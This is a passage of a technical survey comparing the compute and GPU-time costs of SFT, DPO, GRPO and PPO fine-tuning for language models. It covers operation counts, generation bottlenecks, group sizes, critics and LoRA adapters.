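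The rules leave out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in attention, which grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), the report on a code-generation model, puts this work at 6 × length × width × layers per token in training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 28 layers and a width of 1,536, this adds 3 per cent to the estimate at 1,000 tokens and 23 per cent at 8,192.

The estimate also depends on which parameters $N$ includes. The 2020 study left out the embedding matrix, which holds a row of numbers for every vocabulary entry. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that this can bias estimates for small models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the matrix has 233 million of the 1.54 billion parameters, and the output layer uses it again to score the vocabulary, so $N$ should include it.

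### Cost per prompt

SFT makes one training pass over one answer, which takes $6NL$. In DPO, the policy makes a training pass over both answers ($12NL$) and the reference model makes a forward pass over both ($4NL$). The total is $16NL$, or 2.7 times as much computation as SFT. This assumes a ready-made dataset. Generating both answers with the starting model would add another $4NL$.

A GRPO rollout costs $2NL$ to generate and $6NL$ to train on. A drift penalty adds $2NL$ for the reference model. The trainer may spend another $2NL$ on computing the log-probabilities that the policy gave each token before the update. It can skip this step if it makes only one update per batch of rollouts, because the update's own forward pass produces the same numbers, as Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, point out. A rollout therefore costs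 between $8NL$ and $12NL$, which gives the following totals for a group of eight:

| Method | Generation | Policy update | Other forward passes | Total per prompt | Relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 6NL | 0 | 6NL | 1 |
| DPO | 0 | 12NL | 4NL | 16NL | 2.7 |
| GRPO, no extra passes | 16NL | 48NL | 0 | 64NL | 10.7 |
| GRPO, one extra pass | 16NL | 48NL | 16NL | 80NL | 13.3 |
| GRPO, two extra passes | 16NL | 48NL | 32NL | 96NL | 16 |

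GRPO's computation per prompt is proportional to the group size. With the 64 rollouts per question used in *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO would take 85 to 128 times as much computation per prompt as SFT. PPO takes more computation per rollout than GRPO because it also has to train the critic. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) counts a forward and a backward pass for training the critic, or at least $6NL$ if the critic is as large as the policy.

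Published GRPO totals are hard to compare because papers count different things. Latif and colleagues get $10N$ per token by including the reference model. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also gets $10N$, but with a separate pass for the old log-probabilities instead of a reference model. *sGPO* (2026) starts from $10N$ and raises it to $12N$ for software overhead. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gets only $8N$, even with a reference model, because it counts one forward pass through the policy. GRPO needs two, one to generate the answer and another to train on it.

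### A worked example in GPU-hours

Suppose a lab has 10,000 prompts, answers of 1,000 tokens and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and makes one pass over the data on a single A100. *PAPI* (2025) gives the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second. Training never reaches the peak, so we assume 40 per cent of it, or about 125 trillion operations per second.

SFT then needs 6 × 1.5 billion × 1,000 × 10,000 operations, or $9 \times 10^{16}$, which takes 12 minutes. DPO takes 32 minutes. GRPO with eight rollouts takes 2.1 to 3.2 hours. The GRPO estimate assumes, unrealistically, that the GPU also runs at 40 per cent of its peak while generating.

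### What changes the ratios

The GPU processes the prompt as well as the answer, even though the loss ignores the prompt's tokens. DPO normally processes the prompt twice per pair, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), and a GRPO update processes it once per rollout. Long prompts therefore increase the computation for all three methods by about the same proportion. The increase is slightly smaller for GRPO if the inference engine processes the prompt only once for the whole group.

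**Gradient checkpointing** adds a second forward pass. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) puts the resulting training computation at $8N$ per token, four times that of a forward pass alone. The extra pass should lower throughput by 25 per cent, somewhat more than the 18 per cent that Shi and colleagues measured.

With LoRA, the frozen matrices need no weight gradients, which removes one of the three large multiplications per layer and reduces training to about $4N$ floating-point operations per token. Generation and the reference model's passes take as much computation as before, so the ratio of DPO's and GRPO's computation to SFT's increases.

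| Setting | SFT | DPO | GRPO, 8 rollouts | DPO / SFT | GRPO / SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic count | 6NL | 16NL | 64–96NL | 2.7 | 10.7–16 |
| Prompt as long as the answer | 12NL | 32NL | 114–178NL | 2.7 | 9.5–14.8 |
| Checkpointing | 8NL | 20NL | 80–112NL | 2.5 | 10–14 |
| LoRA | 4NL | 12NL | 48–80NL | 3 | 12–20 |
| LoRA and checkpointing | 6NL | 16NL | 64–96NL | 2.7 | 10.7–16 |

LoRA's saving of a third may not show up in practice. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed forward and backward passes on an A100 with four sequences at a time. For models of 1.1 and 1.5 billion parameters, the passes took 11 to 36 per cent longer with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Ko attributes this to the many small multiplications that the adapters add, which the GPU runs one after another. The timings leave out the optimiser step, which takes much less work with LoRA.

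Three epochs of SFT take three times as much computation as one. DPO can save the reference model's results from a single pass, so three epochs take $40NL$ operations per pair, or 2.2 times as many as three epochs of SFT. GRPO can also reuse its rollouts. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts $2N$ operations for every token generated and $6N$ for every token trained on, so two updates from one rollout take $14NL$. Computing the old log-probabilities adds $2NL$, which brings the total to $16NL$, the same as two fresh rollouts with one update each. Reuse can still save time, since generation is slower than its operation count suggests.

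Two experiments suggest that the count is a fair but inexact guide to how much adding or removing a pass over existing text changes the time per step. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph*, trained Qwen3-4B with LoRA and checkpointing, and skipped the backward pass for one randomly chosen answer in each pair. This reduces the work from $16NL$ to $12NL$, which should make steps 1.33 times as fast, and the measured speedup was 1.43 times. *OPPO* (2026) added one forward pass per rollout to GRPO, which should make steps take 25 per cent longer if the work was $8NL$ before the addition. The time per step rose by 35 per cent, from 12.4 to 16.8 seconds.

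### Why generation takes longer than the count suggests

Generation accounts for at most a quarter of GRPO's operations in full fine-tuning, or a third with LoRA, but it often takes most of the time. To produce each token, the GPU has to read every weight from memory. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per sequence, so the GPU does one operation per byte read for each sequence. An A100 can read 1,935 GB per second, according to *PAPI*, and do 161 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. When it generates a single sequence, more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

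When a GPU generates several sequences together, it reads the weights once at each step for all of them, but it reads a separate KV cache for each sequence. The table applies this to the 80 million tokens in the worked example, using Qwen2.5-1.5B's cache of 28,672 bytes per token and an average of 500 cached tokens per sequence. It assumes that the GPU reads at full speed and does nothing else.

| Sequences at once | Time per step | Arithmetic capacity in use | Total generation time |
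|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 ms | 0.6% | 35 hours |
| 8 | 1.6 ms | 5% | 4.5 hours |
| 64 | 2.0 ms | 30% | 42 minutes |
| 256 | 3.4 ms | 71% | 18 minutes |

Based on the operation count, generation would take 32 minutes. If the lab generates one group of eight sequences at a time, it takes at least 4.5 hours, and the cheapest version of the GRPO run takes about 6 hours instead of 2.1. Generating 256 sequences at a time could in theory take less than 32 minutes.

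Real systems fall short of these limits. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) calculated that an RTX 3090 could process at most 316 samples per second, one at a time, with a 1.48-billion-parameter model, but measured a peak of 200. Batches larger than eight did not help, which the paper attributes to the time spent reading weights. That explanation is doubtful, because a larger batch spreads the same reading over more samples. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives a more plausible reason why small batches run slowly on large GPUs. In its tests of a 3-billion-parameter model with 32 sequences, the multiplications were too small to occupy all of an H100's processing units. Those tests used 32-bit arithmetic, which is unusual for generation.

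Even with large batches, the GPU can spend much of its time waiting for data. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that attention spent over half its processing cycles stalled on memory access. Running more than one copy of OPT-1.3B on the same H100 raised throughput by 34 per cent, so a single copy had left much of the card idle. OPT is an older design in which every attention head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a sixth as many key-value heads as attention heads, so memory stalls should slow it less.

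A faster GPU does not necessarily solve the problem. The H100 has about three times the A100's peak arithmetic speed but less than twice its memory bandwidth, so it needs even more sequences at once to use that speed fully. Extra GPUs also can't shorten a single answer much, because each token depends on the ones before it. At 1.55 milliseconds per token, an answer of 8,192 tokens takes 12.7 seconds. If every step includes an answer of that length, 500 steps take at least 1.8 hours, however many GPUs share the other rollouts. Splitting the model itself across GPUs can reduce this time but adds communication between them.

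A count of operations can greatly underestimate GPU time, as it did for the GRPO run by Latif and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 19,200 rollouts, which took $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations by their count. One A100 running at 40 per cent of peak speed would do that in an hour. The run took 5.7 hours on eight A100s, or 45.7 GPU-hours, so it used less than 1 per cent of their arithmetic capacity. This was partly because generation was slow, but also because only one GPU trained while the other seven generated, and because the run depended on an external model to score the answers.

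### Cost per run

A GRPO run can need fewer operations in total than an SFT run, even though GRPO needs more per prompt. With eight rollouts and answers of equal length, this happens when GRPO processes fewer than one prompt for every 11 to 16 examples that SFT processes, counting repeats across epochs.

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with SFT for three epochs on 46,000 worked solutions, then with GRPO for 50 steps of 128 prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. Answers in both stages were about 4,200 tokens long.

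| Stage | Prompts processed | Cost per prompt | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 3 epochs | 138,000 | 6NL | 2.43 × 10¹⁹ |
| GRPO, 50 steps | 6,400 | 64NL | 1.20 × 10¹⁹ |

GRPO used almost 11 times as much computation per prompt as SFT, but half as much in total. The GRPO estimate may be slightly low, because it leaves out a separate pass for the old log-probabilities, which may have been needed to make two updates from each batch of rollouts. Including that pass would raise GRPO's total to $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, still well below SFT's. GRPO could nonetheless have taken longer than SFT, because operations run more slowly in generation than in training and the estimate doesn't account for this.

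The result depends on stopping GRPO early. The full schedule was 500 steps, which would take about five times as much computation as the SFT stage at the same answer length. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 52.2 after SFT, 55.6 after the short GRPO run and 57.0 after the full run. The short run used a learning rate five times higher, so it was not equivalent to the first tenth of the full run.

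*DeepSeekMath* used more than five times as many problems for SFT as for GRPO, but sampled 64 rollouts for each GRPO problem. If answers are equally long and each rollout takes $10NL$ operations, one pass through the GRPO set would take about 20 times as many operations as one pass through the SFT set.

SFT can also increase the computation needed for a later GRPO stage by teaching the model to write longer answers. Limozin and colleagues used solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large, wordy reasoning model, for SFT, and the policy's rollouts then averaged 4,200 tokens. Two methods that mixed SFT and reinforcement learning from the start averaged 2,200 and 3,000. Each longer rollout needs 40 to 90 per cent more operations, and generation time increases by at least as much.

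## Generating answers: measured time and the choice of group size

Generating answers accounts for at most a third of the operations in a GRPO run, but it takes at least half of the measured time, and sometimes nearly all of it.

### Measured shares of training time

Generation took the lowest share of GRPO training time with the smallest model. Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026) timed GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B with four A40 GPUs in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, and generation took at least half of the total across a range of batch sizes. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured 91 to 98 per cent for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on H800 GPUs in *FASTGRPO*. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generation took about six times as long as updating when answers were short (86 per cent of the combined time), and over 20 times as long after training had made them longer (over 95 per cent).

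*Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) reports a share of about 95 per cent when training LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a 48 GB RTX 6000 Ada. The task was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which the model chooses one action at a time and reads the result. Each of the eight rollouts in a group could last up to 30 actions, so one group took up to 240 calls to the model.

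Part of the difference probably arises because answers of uneven length use the GPU poorly. Within a batch, the longest answer was typically three to five times as long as the shortest. As the short ones finish, fewer answers share each reading of the weights, and the last one runs almost alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that generation time rises in proportion to length, but update time roughly does too, so length alone would leave the ratio unchanged. In a separate timing by Jiang and colleagues, with a fixed batch of 640 on eight GH200 GPUs, the time to generate and check answers grew faster than the average answer length, which is consistent with an effect of uneven lengths.

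Generation's share of the time also depends on the set-up. Zhang and colleagues gave each GPU four prompts with eight answers each, and 32 sequences are far too few to keep an H800 busy. Their baseline software also kept finished answers in the batch until the longest one ended. Removing each answer as soon as it finished made generation 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast, although it would still have taken roughly 90 per cent of the time or more. In ALFWorld, every action is a short call with its own overhead. Slow updates also lower generation's share, so the 50 per cent on the A40s need not mean that generation was fast there.

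The share limits what faster generation can achieve. If generation takes a fraction $s$ of the time and becomes $g$ times as fast, the whole run speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/g}$$

If $s$ is 0.95, generating answers 2.8 times as fast makes the whole run 2.6 times as fast. If $s$ is 0.5, the same speedup makes the run only 1.5 times as fast, and even instant generation would only halve the run time.

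### Inference engines on shared or separate GPUs

A dedicated inference engine such as vLLM is the most basic remedy, but a lab can still lose a lot of time to the code around the engine. Red Hat's *async grpo open fast and performant* (2025) compared three training libraries that all generated with vLLM. With eight rollouts per prompt, Red Hat's own library completed 11 times as many steps per hour as TRL, the Hugging Face library with the trainers described earlier, and 42 per cent more than verl, another open-source library. With 32 rollouts, its lead over verl was 29 per cent. These are a vendor's tests of early 2025 versions, and TRL was about to gain shared-GPU generation, which its developers expected to double its speed.

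Part of that code determines whether generation and training take turns on the same GPUs or run on separate ones. According to the chipmaker AMD, they usually take turns in verl. *vLLM Serving for GRPO Training*, a software guide, recommends sharing for a lab with one GPU and separation for a lab with two or more, so that generation and training can overlap.

That advice is doubtful with two GPUs when generation takes most of the time. Suppose a step takes 100 seconds on one GPU, 95 of them for generation and 5 for training, and both jobs split perfectly across GPUs. Two GPUs that share both jobs need 50 seconds. If one only generates and the other only trains, the step takes 95 seconds even with complete overlap, because the training GPU is idle for 90 of them. With eight GPUs, seven of them generating, the step takes 13.6 seconds, against 12.5 for sharing. Separation is faster only if it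 saves more than this difference by avoiding the swaps and letting training continue while a few long answers finish. A second GPU also adds little if the batch is too small for generation time to rise with the number of answers.

### Generating with slightly old weights

AMD notes that a synchronous trainer waits for the whole batch to finish before it updates the model, even when generation runs on separate GPUs. One very long answer can therefore hold up everything else. Asynchronous training avoids this by putting finished answers in a buffer, so the trainer can use them while the engine generates others. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* compares sixteen open-source libraries built for this method.

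The drawback is that some answers come from weights that are several updates old. *Asynchronous GRPO*, the manual for an experimental TRL trainer, describes a cap on this age. By default, the maximum number of requests in progress is the cap multiplied by the number of samples per update. With a cap of four updates and 64 samples per update, the engine works on up to 256 answers at once. Generating more would be wasteful because the trainer discards answers that are too old. The engine and the trainer must also run on separate GPUs, so a lab with only one GPU can't use this method.

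The harm from the delay depends on its length. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiment, old answers became clearly worse training material, but they were generated before the run began. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, trained partly on answers generated up to four batches earlier and still matched GRPO's accuracy. Trainers can also filter out the tokens whose probabilities have changed most since generation. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, ignore any token whose probability has fallen below half its original value or risen above five times that value.

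### Moving the new weights to the engine

After every update, the engine needs the new weights. vLLM (2026) offers two ways to transfer them: a broadcast between separate GPUs, or shared memory when the trainer and the engine use the same GPU. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the broadcast sends 14 GB per step. That takes about a second or less inside a typical server, but at least 11 seconds between machines on a 10-gigabit network. An 11-second transfer adds about 4% to a five-minute step and about 37% to a 30-second step.

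Most of those 14 GB don't need to be sent. According to Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026), about 99 per cent of the 16-bit weights are identical from one update to the next. This is probably because small changes to the 32-bit weights disappear in the 16-bit copy through the rounding described earlier. Sending only the changed weights cut the transfer for Qwen3-0.6B from 1.2 GB to between 20 and 35 MB.

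With LoRA, the frozen weights can stay in the engine while the trainer sends only the adapter. *Reinforcement learning for LLMs with GRPO and LoRA*, a guide to Union's training software, gives the adapter's size as a few megabytes. A rank-16 adapter covering every matrix in the layers of Qwen2.5-7B is larger, at about 80 MB in 16-bit numbers, but takes under a tenth of a second to send over the same network. The trainer saves the adapter files without merging them into the full model, then signals vLLM to load them. Because the adapter isn't merged, the engine has to compute its output separately for each token, which slows generation a little.

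### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the arithmetic capacity that generation leaves idle. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the policy checks all of them in one forward pass. The rule for accepting tokens leaves the distribution of answers used for training unchanged.

Speculative decoding works best with few sequences, whereas GRPO starts with many. When a batch already keeps the GPU busy, wrong guesses slow generation. Zhang and colleagues found that settings tuned for one sequence could make large batches slower than ordinary generation. Three existing methods sped up whole GRPO runs by only 1.1 to 1.3 times on average. The draft model also takes up GPU memory, and its guesses get worse as training changes the policy.

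*FASTGRPO* adjusts the amount of guessing to the number of unfinished answers, $B$. The policy checks $C/B$ guessed tokens per answer, where $C$ is the number of tokens at which the GPU becomes fully busy. If $C$ were 256, the policy would check 8 tokens for each of 32 answers, then 64 for each when only 4 were left. The draft model keeps learning from the policy's new answers, which takes 2 to 3 per cent of the total training time. Together these changes made runs 2.35 to 2.72 times as fast, but part of that gain came from comparing them with a slow baseline that did not drop finished answers. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, dropping them was enough to make runs 1.47 times as fast. The full method made them 2.49 times as fast, or 1.7 times as fast as a baseline that drops finished answers. A lab that already uses vLLM can expect a speedup nearer 1.7 times.

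*NgramRL* (Pandey, Park and colleagues, 2026) stores sequences of tokens from earlier answers to the same prompt in ordinary memory and proposes them again when the prompt returns, so it needs no draft model. In runs with two A100s and 15 passes over the data, Qwen3-8B averaged 4.0 tokens per forward pass on school mathematics, 5.9 on database queries and 2.7 on programming problems. These figures overstate the speedup, because looking up guesses and scheduling the next step left the GPU idle for 29 per cent of each cycle in the first version. Preparing likely guesses in advance made generation up to 1.38 times as fast as in that version.

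The cache cannot help with prompts that the policy has never answered, so it helps only from the second pass over the data. Much of the learning may be over by then. In the runs by Jiang and colleagues, models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters made about 80 per cent of their final improvement during the first pass over the MATH problems. A lab with little GPU time may do better to stop early than to speed up the later passes.

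### Groups with no contrast

A time profile records how long generation took, but not whether the policy learned from it. The policy learns nothing from groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, yet these take as long to generate as useful groups of the same length.

The chance of a useful group follows from the chance $p$ that the policy solves the problem in one attempt. The $G$ attempts are independent, so all of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that the group contains both right and wrong answers is therefore

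$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Chance of solving the problem once | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (or 99%) | 4% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 10% (or 90%) | 34% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 30% (or 70%) | 75% | 94% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Larger groups are more often mixed, but the policy has to generate more answers for each mixed group. At $p = 0.1$, it generates an average of 11.6 answers per mixed group with $G = 4$, 14.0 with $G = 8$ and 19.6 with $G = 16$. Larger groups also give a better estimate of the average reward and more weight to rare successes. The single right answer in the pen example had an advantage of 1.73. If it were the only right answer in a group of 16, its advantage would be 3.87.

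The formula applies to one problem at a time. A dataset on which the policy averages 50 per cent could consist entirely of problems that it always solves and problems that it never solves, in which case no group would be mixed. Real datasets produce both mixed and unmixed groups. With $G = 8$, Zhang and colleagues discarded about 20 per cent of groups on mathematics problems of medium difficulty. With the same group size on 100 ALFWorld tasks, Zhai and Wang found 25 groups in which every attempt failed and 14 in which every attempt succeeded. If those 39 groups took as long on average as the others, they accounted for about 37 per cent of total training time.

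That time is hard to recover because no one can be certain that a group's outcomes will be uniform until the group finishes. Zhai and Wang compared the eight action sequences in each group after 10 of the 30 steps and stopped the group if they were nearly identical. This rule stopped 17 of the 39 uniform groups and, by mistake, 4 of the 61 mixed ones. Because a third of the work was already done, stopping those 17 groups could save at most 11.3 per cent of generation. With the rule, full training runs finished 10.7 per cent sooner. Success on 50 unseen tasks rose by an average of 2.5 percentage points over four runs, or little more than one task.

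### Group sizes in experiments

Ghosh and colleagues compared $G = 4$ with $G = 16$ on a server with eight A100s. They trained three models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on eight other sets. The scores below are percentages of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over two training runs.

| Model | GSM-Plus: before | G = 4 | G = 16 | OpenMath2: before | G = 4 | G = 16 |
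|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 34.8 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 59.1 | 62.2 |
| Nemotron-Mini-4B | 9.1 | 19.5 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.5 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 25.6 | 40.3 | 30.8 | 26.9 | 27.8 | 29.3 |

The smallest model benefited most consistently from the larger group, scoring higher at $G = 16$ on seven of the eight test sets. The larger models had mixed results, and the 7-billion-parameter model did far better on GSM-Plus with the smaller group. Most of the other differences were between 1 and 3 points, although the larger group required four times as many answers per prompt. Training on programming problems also produced mixed results. Doubling the group from 4 to 8 raised the scores of the smallest and largest models on Codeforces, a set of competition problems, by about one point each, but the 4-billion-parameter model scored lower after training than before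 it, whichever group size was used.

In *QLPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that going from 8 to 16 answers per prompt multiplied training time by 2.13 for the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR and by 1.74 for Qwen2.5-3B. Average accuracy on five test sets hardly changed, going from 58.4 to 58.2 per cent for DeepScaleR and from 43.0 to 43.3 per cent for Qwen. The models also wrote longer answers after training with 16 answers per prompt, which probably contributed to the extra time.

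They also tried generating 16 answers but training on only 8 of them. The selection kept the proportion of right and wrong answers while favouring short right answers and long wrong ones. Accuracy matched the other runs, and training took only 1.04 and 1.13 times as long as with ordinary groups of 8. The increase was this small partly because the selection taught the models to write much shorter answers, so the result does not mean that a lab can double the number of answers it generates with little extra training time.

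Much larger groups can improve accuracy further, but the policy has to generate many more answers. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with plain GRPO, using either 16 or 128 rollouts per prompt. The best average accuracy on mathematics tests was 41.3 per cent with 16 rollouts, reached after 2 million generated answers, and 44.0 per cent with 128, reached after 16 million. For Qwen3-8B, going from 16 to 64 rollouts raised the best score from 47.1 to 47.3 per cent and the number of answers from 0.63 to 1.56 million. Groups of about 8 to 16 seem a sensible starting point, with larger ones reserved for problems that the policy rarely solves.

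### Giving some prompts more rollouts than others

With a fixed group size, the policy generates as many answers to problems it cannot solve or has already mastered as to problems it can learn from. In Pilot-Commit, a method by Kim and colleagues, the policy first makes a few trial attempts at three times as many prompts as it needs. It then generates the remaining answers only for prompts with a trial success rate between 12.5 and 75 per cent. The range favours hard problems because the policy is likely to improve on them, while easier ones will soon stop producing groups with both right and wrong answers.

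For models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and groups of 64 or 128, Pilot-Commit reached the target accuracy with a third fewer rollouts than GRPO. The advertised maximum, 1.9 times fewer, comes from a model with 14 billion parameters. With groups of 16 the advantage shrank to between 1.0 and 1.4 times, and the cost of the trials explains why:

| Answers generated per batch of 128 training prompts | Groups of 64 | Groups of 16 |
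|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Pilot-Commit | 12,288 | 4,096 |
| DAPO | 24,576 | 6,144 |

Pilot-Commit generates 1.5 times as many answers per batch as GRPO when groups have 64 answers, and twice as many when they have 16. At the smaller size, each batch must therefore improve the model twice as much to match GRPO's improvement per answer, so a small lab that uses small groups gains the least from trial attempts. DAPO, which generates full groups for all 384 prompts and discards the uniform groups, needed 2.3 to 4.0 times as many answers as Pilot-Commit wherever it reached the target with models of this size.

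Jiang and colleagues' method, VIGOR, keeps the total number of answers fixed instead. All prompts start with two answers. The half with the most varied rewards get four more each, half of those get another eight, and half of those get another sixteen. Of 64 prompts, 32 end up with 2 answers, 16 with 6, 8 with 14 and 8 with 30, for an average of 8.

VIGOR's main benefit is that it reaches results similar to GRPO's with fewer rollouts. On Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO needed 2.3 times as many rollouts as VIGOR to reach a target accuracy. VIGOR's final scores were only slightly higher: 30.1 against 29.5 per cent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 37.9 against 36.6 per cent for the 3-billion model and 51.0 against 49.8 per cent for the 7-billion model. On programming problems, VIGOR matched GRPO's final result on Qwen3-8B with a third fewer rollouts.

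If the policy solves a hard problem 10 per cent of the time, the first two answers differ in only 18 per cent of cases, so VIGOR will usually drop the problem for that update. The four rounds also have to run one after another, and each lasts until its slowest answer is finished. Jiang and colleagues measured almost no delay from this, but they used eight GH200s and batches large enough to keep them busy. On one GPU with a small batch, the extra waiting could offset part of the saving.

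### The group average against a critic

All these methods are meant to get more from groups of answers, which GRPO needs because it has no critic. PPO can compare a single answer with the critic's prediction, so every rollout in a batch can come from a different prompt. Wei and colleagues tested when this is worthwhile in over 1,200 training runs. Only 96 used language models, and the others trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, which take little enough compute to repeat many times.

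Their explanation concerns the direction of each update. Random variation between rollouts makes the direction noisy, and a larger batch averages the noise out. A critic reduces the noise from the start, but errors in its predictions push the updates in a slightly wrong direction, however large the batch. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, they approximate the match between the estimated and the true direction as

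$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A value of 1 is a perfect match. Here $c$ is the best match a method can reach with unlimited rollouts, and $\nu$ measures the method's noise. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. With 16 rollouts, PPO scores 0.30 and GRPO 0.20. With 1,024 rollouts, PPO scores 0.76 and GRPO 0.85. Their scores are equal at a batch of 433 rollouts.

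Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, with up to 4,096 tokens per answer, and Qwen3.5-4B on tasks in a text terminal, with up to 65,536 tokens and 64 turns. They also varied how far PPO relied on the critic's predictions rather than on the final reward. PPO generally led with small batches, and the table gives the batch size at which its lead ended.

| Task | Heavy reliance on the critic | Medium | Light |
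|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 3B | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Terminal tasks, 4B | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

In these language-model runs, GRPO never overtook a version of PPO that relied only lightly on its critic. The comparison favoured PPO in one respect, because the critic had its own pretraining and could see the reference answer and a worked solution. Labs whose problems come with only a final answer could not train exactly the same critic. The terminal results also come from a single training run per setting, so chance differences between runs could have affected the tie.

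Published GRPO runs can fall on either side of these thresholds. Kim and colleagues made four updates from each batch of 128 prompts, so each update used 2,048 rollouts with groups of 64 and 512 with groups of 16. An update with 2,048 rollouts is past every mathematics threshold in the table, while one with 512 is past only the threshold for light reliance. A lab that updates after every 64 rollouts is in the range that favours PPO. It could instead accumulate gradients over more rollouts before each update, but it would then make fewer updates in the same time.

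At equal batch sizes, though, PPO uses more computation than GRPO. Training a critic as large as the policy adds at least $6NL$ operations to a rollout that already takes 8 to $12NL$, an increase of 50 to 75 per cent. With the same computation, GRPO could use a batch 1.5 to 1.75 times as large. Wei and colleagues allowed for this kind of extra computation and still found critics worthwhile at small compute budgets, with diminishing returns at larger ones. A smaller critic would favour PPO further if it predicted rewards equally well, since one a quarter of the policy's size would add only about $1.5NL$.

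A critic is also more useful on longer tasks. Wei and colleagues show that the upper limit on the noise in a simple critic-free method rises in proportion to the number of tokens, because every token adds random variation while the reward stays a single number. If the actual noise rose as fast, doubling the length of the answers would require twice as many answers per batch for an equally good update, so the policy would have to generate four times as many tokens.

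## Experiments with adapters and other memory savings

A lab whose GPU runs out of memory before the first update can save memory by training a LoRA adapter instead of the whole model, storing weights in fewer bits, shortening the backward pass or doing without gradients. Some of these options reduce accuracy or lengthen the run, and these drawbacks can differ between SFT, DPO and GRPO.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning

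The most thorough comparison is *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. For every setting it tried a range of learning rates, which control how far each update moves the weights. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a fit to 14 models), and it seemed to be closer to 15 times in runs of fewer than about 100 steps. A lab that switches to adapters but keeps its old learning rate will probably get poor results and may wrongly blame LoRA.

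For SFT, the company trained for one pass over a set of instructions and part of a set of long reasoning examples. High-rank adapters reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, but then their loss fell more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner this happened. With a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, so small differences between the two may be chance.

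Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, even when both had about 250 million parameters. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch size grew, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so an SFT run can usually avoid this problem by keeping batches small.

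For reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines Lab used a simple algorithm related to GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. On GSM8K and MATH, adapters for Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. The company also trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. At their best learning rates, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning improved almost identically and scored similarly on competition problems outside the training set. LoRA worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning, which could save some trial runs.

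### How much an adapter has to store

The company had expected low ranks to be enough, because each rollout gives the trainer very little information. The advantage only scales each update, whose direction depends on the policy and the tokens it generated. Anything the update reveals about which answers are right must therefore come from the advantage:

$$I(U; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

Here $U$ is the update, $R$ is the unknown rule that assigns rewards and $A$ is the advantage. $I$ is the information the update carries about the rule, and $H$ measures how unpredictable the advantage is. If an answer can only be right or wrong, $H$ is at most roughly one bit, and it is lower when the result is easier to predict. For a problem the policy solves 10 per cent of the time, a rollout provides 0.47 bits on average.

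The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, which provided at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. Other researchers had found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter can store about 6 million bits.

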